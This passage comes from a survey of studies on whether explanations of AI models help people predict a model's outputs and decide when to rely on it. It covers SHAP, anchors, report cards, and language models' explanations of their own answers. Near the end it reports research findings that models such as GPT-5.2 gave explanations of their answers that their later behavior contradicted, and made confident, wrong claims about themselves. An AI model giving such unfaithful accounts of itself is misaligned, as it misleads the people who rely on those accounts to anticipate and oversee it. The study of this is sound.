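The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The comparison with people who worked alone overstates the benefit of descriptions, because those people also lacked the AI. People who saw the AI's answers with descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who saw the answers without them. But with about 25 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain.

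The researchers had expected descriptions to help people override the AI's errors, but this clearly happened only with the woodpeckers. People who saw just the AI's answers identified the birds less accurately than people with no AI, and the descriptions prevented that drop in accuracy. On satellite images, people working alone were about 90% accurate, and those with the AI caught its errors even without the descriptions.

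The second effect, which Cabrera and colleagues describe as more consistent, is that people with descriptions relied more on the AI in the 20 ordinary cases, where it was nearly always right. One plausible reason is that someone who sees eight unexplained errors in 30 cases may start to distrust the AI everywhere. If the descriptions account for seven of those errors, the person has less reason to doubt its other answers. But the significant results again come from comparisons with people who had no AI. Compared with showing the AI's answers alone, adding descriptions raised accuracy by about 7 points on ordinary reviews and 1 point on ordinary satellite images, judging by the midpoints of the reported intervals.

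The lack of improvement on difficult reviews is surprising because each review is either genuine or fake. If the AI is right about only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Reversing the AI's answer on all ten difficult reviews and accepting it on the rest would have given 26 correct answers out of 30. Accepting every answer would have given 22, and even participants with descriptions averaged fewer than that. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to override an answer that was probably wrong. Telling them to choose the opposite answer might have been more useful than giving them an accuracy figure.

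Practice seems to have helped people who were given descriptions: their accuracy rose by about 0.6 points per review, or 18 points over the whole task. However, descriptions did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

### Learning from examples when to defer

The interface in these experiments marked every difficult case. Without such an interface, users need to learn in advance where an AI fails. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach this with selected examples.

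One method for choosing teaching examples assumes that a person decides whether to trust an AI on a new case by recalling similar ones. For each possible example and radius around it, the method estimates how many errors the person would avoid by applying the example's lesson to every case within that radius. It picks the best pair, then repeats the process. Methods such as SP-LIME choose examples that represent the model, whereas this one also takes into account what the person is likely to get wrong.

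The researchers tested it on 150 crowd workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Their simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 worked through nine teaching examples. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, ten typical words from similar passages and two contrasting passages that showed where the lesson stopped applying. They then wrote the lesson in their own words and could consult their notes during the test.

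The test had 15 questions, and the AI answered seven correctly. For each question, people could answer it themselves or let the AI answer. The taught group had to decide without seeing the AI's answer, so when they let it answer, they were in effect predicting that it would be right. An untaught group of 50 could see the AI's answers before deciding.

| Average score | Taught | Untaught |
|---|---|---|
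| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

The scores measure how closely answers matched the correct ones, with a maximum of 100. Teaching made no overall difference, although the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. The last row shows that the taught group had learned little about when the AI would be right. On the questions they left to the AI, they scored barely above the 47 or so they would have got by choosing those questions at random.

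Their written lessons partly explain this. Of the 50 people, 25 identified the right topics. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad (such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians), too narrow, or about the type of question. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. People with accurate lessons scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest, though those with accurate lessons may simply have worked more carefully.

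Even people who had written accurate lessons about the AI's behavior scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI. The AI was always right or always wrong on a given topic, so someone who followed accurate lessons would have scored close to 100 on the topics those lessons covered. These people often didn't act on what they had written.

### Having a language model write the lesson

Half of the participants had failed to find the right lesson, so Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated that step in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. The main task in their study was to decide whether a blurred photo of a road contained a traffic light.

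The method first looks for regions of the data where people rely on the AI wrongly. For the traffic light task, 25 people judged photos without the AI and then with it, which showed both how accurate they were and when they used its answers. A neural network converted each photo into a list of numbers, so that similar photos had similar lists. A region consists of all the photos within some distance of a central point, along with one piece of advice: use the AI or ignore it. The value of a region $N$ with advice $r$ is

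$$G(N,r)=\sum_{i\in N}\left[\ell(y_i,d_i)-\ell(y_i,d_i^{\,r})\right].$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer for photo $i$, $d_i$ is what people currently decide, and $d_i^{\,r}$ is what they would decide if they followed the advice. The loss $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If people make 30 errors on a region of 100 photos and the AI makes 10, the advice "use the AI" would prevent 20 errors. If the AI does badly in a region but people already ignore it there, the advice "ignore the AI" would prevent none. The algorithm adds one region at a time and penalizes regions that are too small, too large or too mixed for a single piece of advice.

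A language model then describes each region from captions of 15 photos inside it and five outside. This first description may be too broad. For a region of empty highways at night, the first description included the highway, the darkness and the weather, but not the lack of traffic, because captions mention cars only when there are some. The algorithm then searches for the photo outside the region that best fits the description and the photo inside that fits it worst. In this case, the outside photo was of a busy city street at night. The language model used these counterexamples to revise the description, which specified an uncongested highway after another round. In a separate test on photos of apples, the method produced "fruit" without outside examples and "apple" with them.

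Finally, users go through one lesson per region. They judge a photo while seeing the AI's answer, then learn whether they and the AI were right. Next, they see the region's description, the advice, how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and more photos from it. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tested this on 50 people per condition. In a second task, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022.

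| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with advice during the test | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| No lessons, with advice during the test | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, which was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). This result is the best evidence in these studies that teaching people about a real AI's weaknesses can improve their decisions.

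The contribution of the written descriptions is less clear. Another group had lessons without descriptions, based on regions that a different algorithm had found. They reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the gain in their own condition was not just due to practice. But the gap between the two kinds of lesson is only 2.2 points, little more than its standard error, and the lessons differed in their regions as well as their descriptions.

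Every group, including the people who had no lessons, also received a card stating the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on certain subgroups. The study therefore measures what lessons add to this written list of strengths and weaknesses, but not whether the list itself helped.

On the exam questions, lessons had no effect. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so ignoring it would probably have helped on few questions. It also explained each answer in one sentence and often expressed uncertainty in the explanation, which already warned people to be careful.

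### Report cards for language models

A language model accepts any text, so no set of rules could cover its inputs. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) instead summarizes what a model does well and badly in one subject at a time. Another language model writes the card for each subject. It reads test questions and the model's answers a few at a time, and merges its comments on each batch with those on earlier ones. A finished card covers about ten topics. According to one card, Llama 3 70B understands Newton's laws well but makes mistakes when identifying action-reaction pairs.

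Yang and colleagues tested whether the cards were specific enough to tell nine models apart. A language model received the cards of two models, along with each model's answers to the same three questions, and had to match the answers to the cards. Random guessing would be right half the time. The language model's accuracy ranged from 62% to 75% across seven exam subjects and averaged 69%. When it had a few sample answers from each model instead of the cards, it averaged 63%.

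Most of this success may come from knowing which model is better overall. The researchers also tested a simple rule that credits the better set of answers to the model with the higher score in the subject. It averaged 67%, only two points below the cards, although it used the answer key, which the language model didn't have. On two sets of questions about safety-related behavior, the cards were right 74% and 80% of the time, far more often than the rule. Sample answers did even better, but much of their advantage disappeared when the researchers removed differences in style.

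The only human readers in the main experiments were 18 volunteers, who rated excerpts for relevance, informativeness and clarity, with average ratings above 4 out of 5. But they saw each excerpt next to a question and the model's answer, so they were judging whether the card fitted an answer they already knew. To anticipate errors, a user has to predict an answer they haven't seen from the card, and people didn't have to do this in either test.

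### Text compared with graph fragments

A plain-language description can still be a surrogate. *GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) produces written rules for graph neural networks, which classify items in a graph by their features and connections. For example, one such neural network assigns topics to scientific papers partly from the papers they are linked to. GnnXemplar picks representative items and has a language model write a short program that recognizes similar ones. The language model corrects the program where its output differs from the neural network's, then translates it into a sentence. On eight datasets, the rules had a fidelity of 78% to 93%.

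The researchers showed 60 people five explanations, each as text and as a fragment of the graph, and asked which version they preferred. People chose text in 200 of 300 cases. The margin was smallest, at 36 to 24, when the fragment was deliberately small and simple. The researchers did not ask anyone to predict a classification from either version.

One of the rules did expose an error. In a dataset of active and inactive website users, inactive users are mostly connected to active ones. The rule for inactive users described the opposite pattern, so it looked wrong. When the researchers checked, they found that the surrogate had accurately described the network, which was misclassifying the neighbors of inactive users as inactive too.

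### Descriptions that go out of date

A correct description of an AI's behavior can become harmful after the AI is updated. Suppose an AI judges 40% of blurred images correctly, and a user working alone judges 70% correctly. A user who has been following the AI on these images can raise their accuracy from 40% to 70% by taking the advice "Ignore the AI on blurred images". If an update then raises the AI's accuracy on these images to 95%, a user who still ignores it will be 25 points less accurate than one who follows it.

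Cabrera and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis after each update to the AI and giving users new descriptions. They suggest this could correct people's expectations before they see the new errors. Their experiments kept the AI fixed, as did both studies by Mozannar and colleagues, so none of these studies tested whether people unlearn an old description when they receive a new one.

### Which cases does the warning cover?

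Even an up-to-date description may be hard to apply. The card in the traffic light study listed the AI's accuracy as 86% for photos without traffic lights and 62% for photos with one to four. But people were supposed to decide whether a photo contained a traffic light, so they would have needed the answer to know which figure applied.

In other cases, users can recognize the subgroup but can't tell which of its cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 60% of blurred images, the user is right on 65%, and their errors are independent. At least one of them is right on $1-0.40\times0.35=86\%$ of these images, so a user who knew whose answer to trust each time would reach that accuracy. A user who knows only the two averages can do no better than ignore the AI on every blurred image, which gives 65% accuracy. An accurate warning about blurred images therefore provides only 5 of the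 26 percentage points that the user could gain over always following the AI.

Report cards can also be too general to predict individual errors. One report card lists combinatorics as a weakness of Llama 3 8B. The model did get aesuch question wrong, answering 1,716 instead of 8,788 when asked how many ways there are to choose three playing cards of different suits. But the description covers every counting problem, including those the model gets right.

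Narrower descriptions would identify errors more precisely, but users would have more of them to remember. Software can remove the need to remember them by checking each case and showing the relevant advice. Mozannar and colleagues tested this in 2023 and found no significant improvement in accuracy on either task, with or without lessons. On the exam questions, people who received the advice without lessons took six seconds longer per question and were 5 points less accurate than people who had only the AI, though the difference in accuracy was not significant after correction.

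## What do users infer about the whole model from explanations of single cases?

People who read several local explanations may notice a recurring reason and expect it to hold for the whole model. Suppose a loan officer reads feature attributions for four approved applicants, all with an income of at least 40,000 and debt below 30%. Low debt counts in favor of all four, so the officer concludes that low debt generally improves an applicant's chances. The next applicant earns 30,000, has debt of 5% and has no guarantor. The officer expects the low debt to help, but the model rejects the application because debt affects its decision only when income is high enough.

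All four explanations were correct, but they left out the condition on which debt's effect depends, so the officer could not see where the pattern stops holding. A user who reads attributions one by one has to combine the cases mentally, whereas a developer can have a computer average the attributions into a ranking.

### How people read a table of SHAP values

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) observed this process with a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The model used seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents, to estimate the risk that a borrower would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk for each. The cells were colored by SHAP value, red if the feature raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. Participants could also load other requests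 or invent one and see the model's prediction.

Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 people with university degrees took part alone through a crowdsourcing site. Six of the 40 thought aloud. They scanned the colors for patterns, and one looked for "global heuristics that always apply". Another soon decided that credit history correlated with the prediction, then loaded more requests and found one that broke the rule. Such outliers guided most of what the six did next. They often copied an outlier into the simulator and changed one value at a time, or compared two requests side by side.

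All six participants realized that features interact, but they often over- or underestimated how much. When an effect surprised them, they remembered it as a short story, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another feature, such as gender, also contributed. Some assumed that the prediction must only rise or only fall as a feature such as the number of dependents increases, and called the model illogical when it didn't. Some also struggled to tell whether an outlier was a one-off or a sign of a general rule.

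Chromik and colleagues suspected an illusion of explanatory depth, a tendency that psychologists first found with everyday devices: people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Participants therefore rated their understanding several times, from 1 to 7:

| Time of rating | With a moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
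| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, people chose which of five ranges contained the predicted risk, and in two they picked the riskiest or safest of three requests. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Taking the test did not lower anyone's average rating, but seeing the results did. Writing an explanation lowered ratings only in the moderated group, who spent more time on it.

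The crowd workers ended up rating their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations. This doesn't show that the explanations left them worse off, because the first rating was just as untested as the later ones. The low test scores don't by themselves show that people had overrated their understanding either. A 4 on the rating scale meant understanding which features matter more than others, and someone can know that without being able to place a risk within a range of 20 points. The drop in ratings after people saw their results is better evidence of an illusion, because it suggests that they had expected to do better. Nobody took the test without having seen explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped.

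### Five methods against a baseline

Hase and Bansal had included that comparison a year earlier. They tested 32 undergraduates, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 predictions about neural networks that classified movie reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as above or below $50,000. In the forward test, students predicted the outputs for the same new cases first after studying 16 other cases without explanations, then after studying those 16 with explanations. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an edited version of a case before and after seeing an explanation of the original.

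Two of the five kinds of explanation were LIME and anchors, which are local rules. The "decision boundary" method showed a series of small edits that would change the output. The "prototype" method showed the most similar case from a stored set, along with the features that mattered for the match. The fifth kind combined the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once people had explanations:

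| Explanation | Movie reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The first two columns divide the predictions by dataset, and the last two divide the same predictions by test. Only the two gains in bold are statistically significant. Among 20 results, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect, and neither gain would remain significant after a strict correction for 20 comparisons. The margins of error are also wide, at 8 to 13 points, so the other methods could still have moderate benefits.

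Only the forward test requires people to generalize from explained cases to unrelated ones. No method clearly helped on that test, and three of the five estimates are slightly negative. All five are positive in the counterfactual test, where the explanation concerned nearly the same case. This pattern suggests that what people learn from a local explanation helps them little with unrelated cases, though the margins are too wide to be sure. Memory may also have affected the results, since students could not look back at the 16 cases while making forward predictions, and some reported that it was hard to remember what they had learned.

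### Learning the features but not the outputs

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested saliency maps, local explanations that highlight the pixels in an image that counted for or against a label. In one example, the map for a photo of a train highlights the lines beneath it, which suggests that the network recognizes trains partly by the rails.

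The 64 participants, who had a technical background, predicted whether a neural network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photos. For each photo, they could study 12 similar photos along with the network's outputs, and half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12. Participants also listed the features they thought the network responded to.

The maps influenced what people noticed. With maps, 83.9% of the features they listed were ones that a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% without. But people predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time with maps and 55.1% without, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045) that amounts to less than one photo out of 14. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photos, including four in which it was wrong, so a person who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%.

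People in all conditions were worst at predicting the network's mistakes. They predicted 79% of its correct detections, but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses. They expected it to be correct on 67% of the photos, but it was correct on 43%. The researchers had deliberately included many photos that the network got wrong, so these figures don't show how well people would predict its behavior on an ordinary mix of photos.

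Someone who has learned from saliency maps that legs matter still doesn't know how much they matter in a photo taken from another angle, or whether a visible head would make up for hidden legs. Maps also can't highlight properties of the whole image, such as poor contrast, and Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may even draw attention away from these properties. When the network misses an animal, the maps show very little.

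### A local explanation with a stated boundary

LIME and saliency maps leave users to guess which other cases an explanation applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) calls this problem unclear coverage. LIME might show that "not" counted toward a positive prediction for "This movie is not bad", and a reader could wrongly expect "not" to have the same effect in "This movie is not very good". The anchor for the first sentence is the rule that if the text contains both "not" and "bad", the model will almost always predict "positive". The reader can see that this rule doesn't apply to the second sentence, because it doesn't contain "bad".

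Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the case to explain and $A$ a rule that $x$ satisfies. Let $z$ be a random variation of $x$, for instance the same sentence with some words replaced. The rule's precision and coverage are

$$\text{prec}(A)=\Pr\left[f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ satisfies }A\right],\qquad \text{cov}(A)=\Pr\left[z\text{ satisfies }A\right].$$

A rule qualifies as an anchor if its precision is at least 95%, or another threshold that the developer chooses. Among the rules that qualify, the algorithm looks for the one with the highest coverage. It builds rules one condition at a time and estimates their precision by running variations through the model. For Ana, with the 100 loan applicants standing in for the variations, the steps would be:

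| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Approve (no conditions) | 55% | 100% |
| Approve if income is at least 40,000 | 77% | 65% |
| Approve if income is at least 40,000 and debt is below 30% | 100% | 50% |

The third rule is Ana's anchor. Unlike the fidelity of a global summary, precision is measured only on the cases to which the rule applies, so the anchor is perfectly precise even though it gives no information about the other 50 applicants, including the five with guarantors.

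Ribeiro and colleagues compared two explanation methods they had invented, anchors and LIME, in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The models predicted people's incomes, predicted whether released prisoners would reoffend, and answered questions about two images. Students saw a model's outputs for some cases, then one or two explanations, and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They were told to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident.

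| Task | LIME: predictions attempted | LIME: correct when attempted | Anchors: predictions attempted | Anchors: correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 89% | 68% | 43% | 100% |
| Income, two explanations | 79% | 90% | 62% | 87% |
| Reoffending, one explanation | 55% | 98% | 25% | 98% |
| Reoffending, two explanations | 63% | 73% | 45% | 96% |
| First image | 72% | 58% | 32% | 93% |
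| Second image | 54% | 76% | 27% | 99% |

Students with anchors were usually right when they made a prediction, and they answered faster on every task. With LIME, their accuracy varied widely, and on the first image it was lower than the 61.5% they achieved with no explanation. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors. Two thought they would be more accurate with LIME, but both were more accurate with anchors.

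### Does the advantage come from the boundary?

Being local can't account for the difference between anchors and LIME, because both explain a single case by running variations of it through the model. Anchors state which cases they apply to, but they also give a rule instead of weights. Many students said a rule was easier to apply than a sum of weights, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. Testing a version of LIME that states which cases it covers would help separate them.

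The pattern of answers does suggest that the boundary mattered, mainly by helping students recognize when they didn't know the answer. Multiplying the two percentages for each method gives the approximate share of all questions that students answered correctly. For income predictions after one explanation, this share was 61% with LIME and 43% with anchors, and LIME was also ahead in the other five rows. But students with LIME got 28% of those income questions wrong, while students with anchors got none wrong.

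This may explain why anchors helped Hase and Bansal's students so little, since they had to make a prediction for every case. The income and reoffending tasks in the 2018 study had two possible outputs. If students had tossed a coin on these tasks instead of answering "I don't know", those with anchors would have done better than those with LIME in two of the four comparisons and worse in the other two. How useful a stated boundary is therefore depends on whether users can act on it, for instance by passing uncertain cases to a colleague.

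An explanation that states its limits also gives users no guidance outside them. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the model rated a review of a "bittersweet" film positive, and the anchor consisted of that one word. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, so the anchor no longer applied, and the output changed to negative. LIME gave small weights to the changed words, which wrongly suggested the output would stay the same. After people saw explanations, only seven of 13 predictions for this review were right, and no method improved on the predictions made before the explanations.

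Anchors can also be too narrow to be useful. For one person whose predicted income was close to the cutoff, the anchor needed nine conditions, including country, race, age and occupation, and would fit hardly anyone else. In simulations with one of the reoffending models, a single anchor covered about 5% of new cases on average. Ten anchors chosen to cover as many cases as possible covered about half. Such a set is close to a global summary, except that it gives no prediction for the remaining cases instead of assigning them a default output.

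### Judging a whole model to be unfair

People also use explanations of single cases to infer whether a model is fair. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, participants saw explanations of seven loan recommendations and judged the model's fairness. The model favored men, and one of the seven scenarios compared a man and a woman who differed only in gender but received different recommendations.

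The researchers compared six ways of displaying local explanations. People who understood the explanations better trusted the model less (the correlation was −0.28), apparently because they noticed more of its bias. A follow-up experiment supported this interpretation, using charts that show how the output changes as one feature varies. When the researchers added the exact size and direction of each feature's effect, people understood the charts better, perceived more bias and trusted the model less. In another experiment, people trusted a fairer model more than the biased one.

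Lower trust was appropriate for the biased model, so a few explained cases led many people toward a correct conclusion about the whole model. The pair that differed only in sex probably made this easier, since it isolated that feature. Some people went further than the evidence allowed and judged even the fairer model to be discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age.

Anchors had the lowest comprehension score in this study, 23.0 compared with 41.2 for LIME. The questions were about what the model recommended in the explained case, which feature had the most influence and which features pushed toward a "yes" or "no". An anchor doesn't rank features, so people had to infer part of the answer. Because the questions didn't cover new cases, the low score doesn't contradict the 2018 result. The study also included SHAP charts, but it didn't retest whether people can generalize from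 SHAP values to new cases.

### Explanations that language models give of their own answers

A language model can explain an answer in words and could, in principle, state exactly when its reasoning applies. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that people considered such explanations very convincing, but that how convincing they were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict the model's other answers.

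Later studies mostly use counterfactual tests like Hase and Bansal's. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, for example, a predictor guesses the model's answer to a related question, first without seeing the model's explanation of its original answer and then after seeing it. In many studies the predictor is a language model, because testing people is slow and expensive.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records from seven datasets, such as patients' symptoms, into short descriptions and asked each model for a yes-or-no judgment. The related question changed at most two features. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, made the predictions. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that explanations achieved:

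$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they achieve 10 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, or gains of 4 to 11 percentage points. A model's own explanations helped more than those from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

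For 5% to 15% of the related questions, however, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to let a car drive on and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, and explained that its principle is not to intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, even though the rule it had stated also covered that case.

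*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit for unusual behavior and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors, ranging from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the models to give better explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behavior that were often wrong. The two papers' results are compatible because a description of a patient has a fixed list of features, so an explanation can name the ones that mattered, while an open-ended prompt can change in too many ways for an explanation to cover.

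Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested 28 people using explanations that GPT-4, by then an old model, gave for its answers to yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. The explanations raised people's accuracy in predicting its answers to related questions from 61.4% to 63.4%, or by about 15 correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model, but a gain this small could be due to chance. People's confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Similarly, the crowd workers in the 2021 study felt they understood more than their test results supported.

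Hong and Roth also had language models make predictions. The models gained much more from explanations than people did, by about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, a language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Results obtained with language models as predictors may therefore not apply to people.

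The participants' written reasons show that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that applied to the new question, such as that US schools give free or cheap lunches only to eligible students. It didn't help when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not addressed. Explanations sometimes misled people by sounding relevant. For example, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and one participant inferred that it would call police work dangerous.

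*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training language models to give explanations that let others predict their behavior. Its example of an easily applied explanation is "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". If that statement were true, users could predict from it whether the model would refuse any given prompt, so it is a global summary of one behavior rather than an explanation of a single answer.

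## Which format has helped more in direct comparisons?

Neither format clearly did better in the main direct comparisons, which didn't test how well users could predict a model's outputs. They measured whether people picked out the right features, thought a model was fair, wrote good rules for relying on it or made correct decisions. The simplest test of prediction would give one group of users a global summary and a similar group local explanations, then ask both to predict the model's outputs for the same new cases. The MUSE researchers had planned to compare the formats on questions with right answers, but they ended up asking only which one people preferred.

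### One path or every rule

In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues used small decision trees that predict whether a patient will develop coronary heart disease within ten years. Each tree is a branching series of questions about the patient, with a prediction at the end of each path.

The local explanation described one patient's path in a sentence. In the paper's example, Mr. Bender is at high risk because his BMI is not healthy and he drinks more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day, even though he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is not high. The global explanation listed all four rules that lead to "high risk" and added that Mr. Bender met the fourth, so it contained everything in the local explanation.

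The researchers recruited 50 people online and analyzed the answers of 49, most of them aged 30 or under. Everyone saw both formats, each with an easier and a harder tree, as well as a list of features with positive SHAP scores. After each explanation, people ticked the features that they thought had influenced the prediction. The error score is the share of features that they wrongly ticked or wrongly left out. They also rated two statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree):

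| Explanation | Error in choosing features | "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | "This explanation is long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP list, easier tree | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Local, easier tree | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Global, easier tree | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Local, harder tree | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Global, harder tree | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

People made significantly more errors with the global explanation at both levels of difficulty, but the researchers used a different answer key for each format. The correct features were those on the patient's path for a local explanation and all the features in the tree for a global one. In the example, the local key has four features and the global key has five. Someone who learned the same thing from either format and ticked only BMI and alcohol would therefore make two errors by the local key and three by the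 global key.

The researchers asked which features influenced this patient's risk, so a person who read the global explanation perfectly and ticked only the four features that mattered for Mr. Bender would still have got one wrong. The two formats also described different trees. The easier local tree was for women aged 70 to 79, and the easier global tree was for women aged 60 to 84. So the higher error with global summaries doesn't show that they give people worse expectations.

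People rated their understanding of how the model would treat another patient about the same after reading a single path as after reading every rule for high risk. But Mr. Bender's path doesn't show that the model also predicts high risk for some patients with a healthy BMI, because of their HDL cholesterol. Sivaprasad and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the model's output for another patient, so it's unknown whether they could have used the additional rules.

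The paper also reports that most participants preferred global explanations. This conclusion comes from an algorithm that sorted the 49 participants into three groups by their ratings and scores: 11 who strongly favored local explanations, 22 who leaned toward global ones and 16 who strongly favored global ones. Such an algorithm produces groups even when the data contain no distinct groups. The two formats' average ratings for understandability and completeness also did not differ significantly.

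### Judging whether a model is fair

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked about 160 Mechanical Turk workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They compared four kinds of explanation, two global and two local, and found that some made the model seem less fair than others did. They also concluded that people may need one kind of explanation to notice problems affecting the whole model and another to notice unequal treatment of particular defendants.

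This is plausible given what each format contains. A global summary can show that a model uses race, while a local explanation can show that a particular defendant would have received a different output if he had been of another race. An auditor might not work that out from the summary. People's existing views about fairness also affected how they responded to each kind of explanation. The experiment measured judgments of fairness, so it doesn't show which format would have helped these workers predict the model's next output.

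### Writing rules for when to trust a model

*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) used a task closer to predicting many cases. The researchers recruited 240 Mechanical Turk workers to act as content moderators and analyzed the results of 234. Each worker chose keywords that marked where a neural text classifier could be trusted. If a comment contained one of those keywords and the classifier labeled it toxic, the system would report it. To choose good keywords, workers had to find out where the classifier was usually right.

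The classifier had learned from Wikipedia comments. Half of the workers wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments and half for Reddit comments, on which it was much less reliable. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the tool:

- the classifier's labels only
- labels, with the words behind each "toxic" label highlighted (a local explanation)
- labels, highlights and a list of the 15 words that the classifier relied on most often (a global explanation)
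- no information from the classifier, in which case the system reported every comment that contained a keyword

No group received the list without the highlights, so the study measures what a global summary adds to local explanations but can't show which of the two helps more.

Lai and colleagues measured precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. On Wikipedia, all three groups that saw the classifier's labels did better than the group that didn't, and explanations made no significant difference. On Reddit, people who had the list produced less precise sets of rules than people who saw only the labels (p = 0.028). The paper reports no significant difference between people with the list and people with only the highlights, the comparison that isolates the list's effect.

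The harm appeared only when the researchers combined all of a person's rules, because common keywords then counted for more. Suppose one keyword matches 1,000 reported comments, half of them toxic, and another matches 100 different ones, 90 of them toxic. The average precision of the two rules is 70%, but only 54% of the combined comments (590 of 1,100) are toxic. Lai and colleagues suspect that the list led people to choose common but imprecise words.

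People's behavior fits this explanation. Those with the list chose far more of the words on it than the other groups did, and wrote more rules per minute than people who saw only labels. But only six of the 15 words on the Reddit list marked comments on which the classifier was more precise than it was overall. "Stupid" and "hate," for example, did not. The list accurately showed which words the classifier relied on, but the moderators needed to know which words marked comments it classified well.

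### When researchers count anchors as global

The user study in Ribeiro and colleagues' 2018 paper on anchors provides no evidence that global summaries are better than local explanations. It compared anchors with LIME, and both explain a single case. Participants received no global summary and didn't have to look for the model's weaknesses. Yet Mohseni and colleagues cite the paper in their survey as having compared global explanations of a classifier with explanations of single cases, and having found the global ones better for finding the model's weaknesses.

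The same classification affects a more recent comparison by Cau and Spano (2025). *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* reanalyzes two of their experiments, both with people recruited online. In the first, 146 people decided on loan applications with advice from a random forest, and in the second, 96 people screened job candidates with advice from a different kind of tree-based model. Each person saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and either a local explanation or one the researchers call "model-centric".

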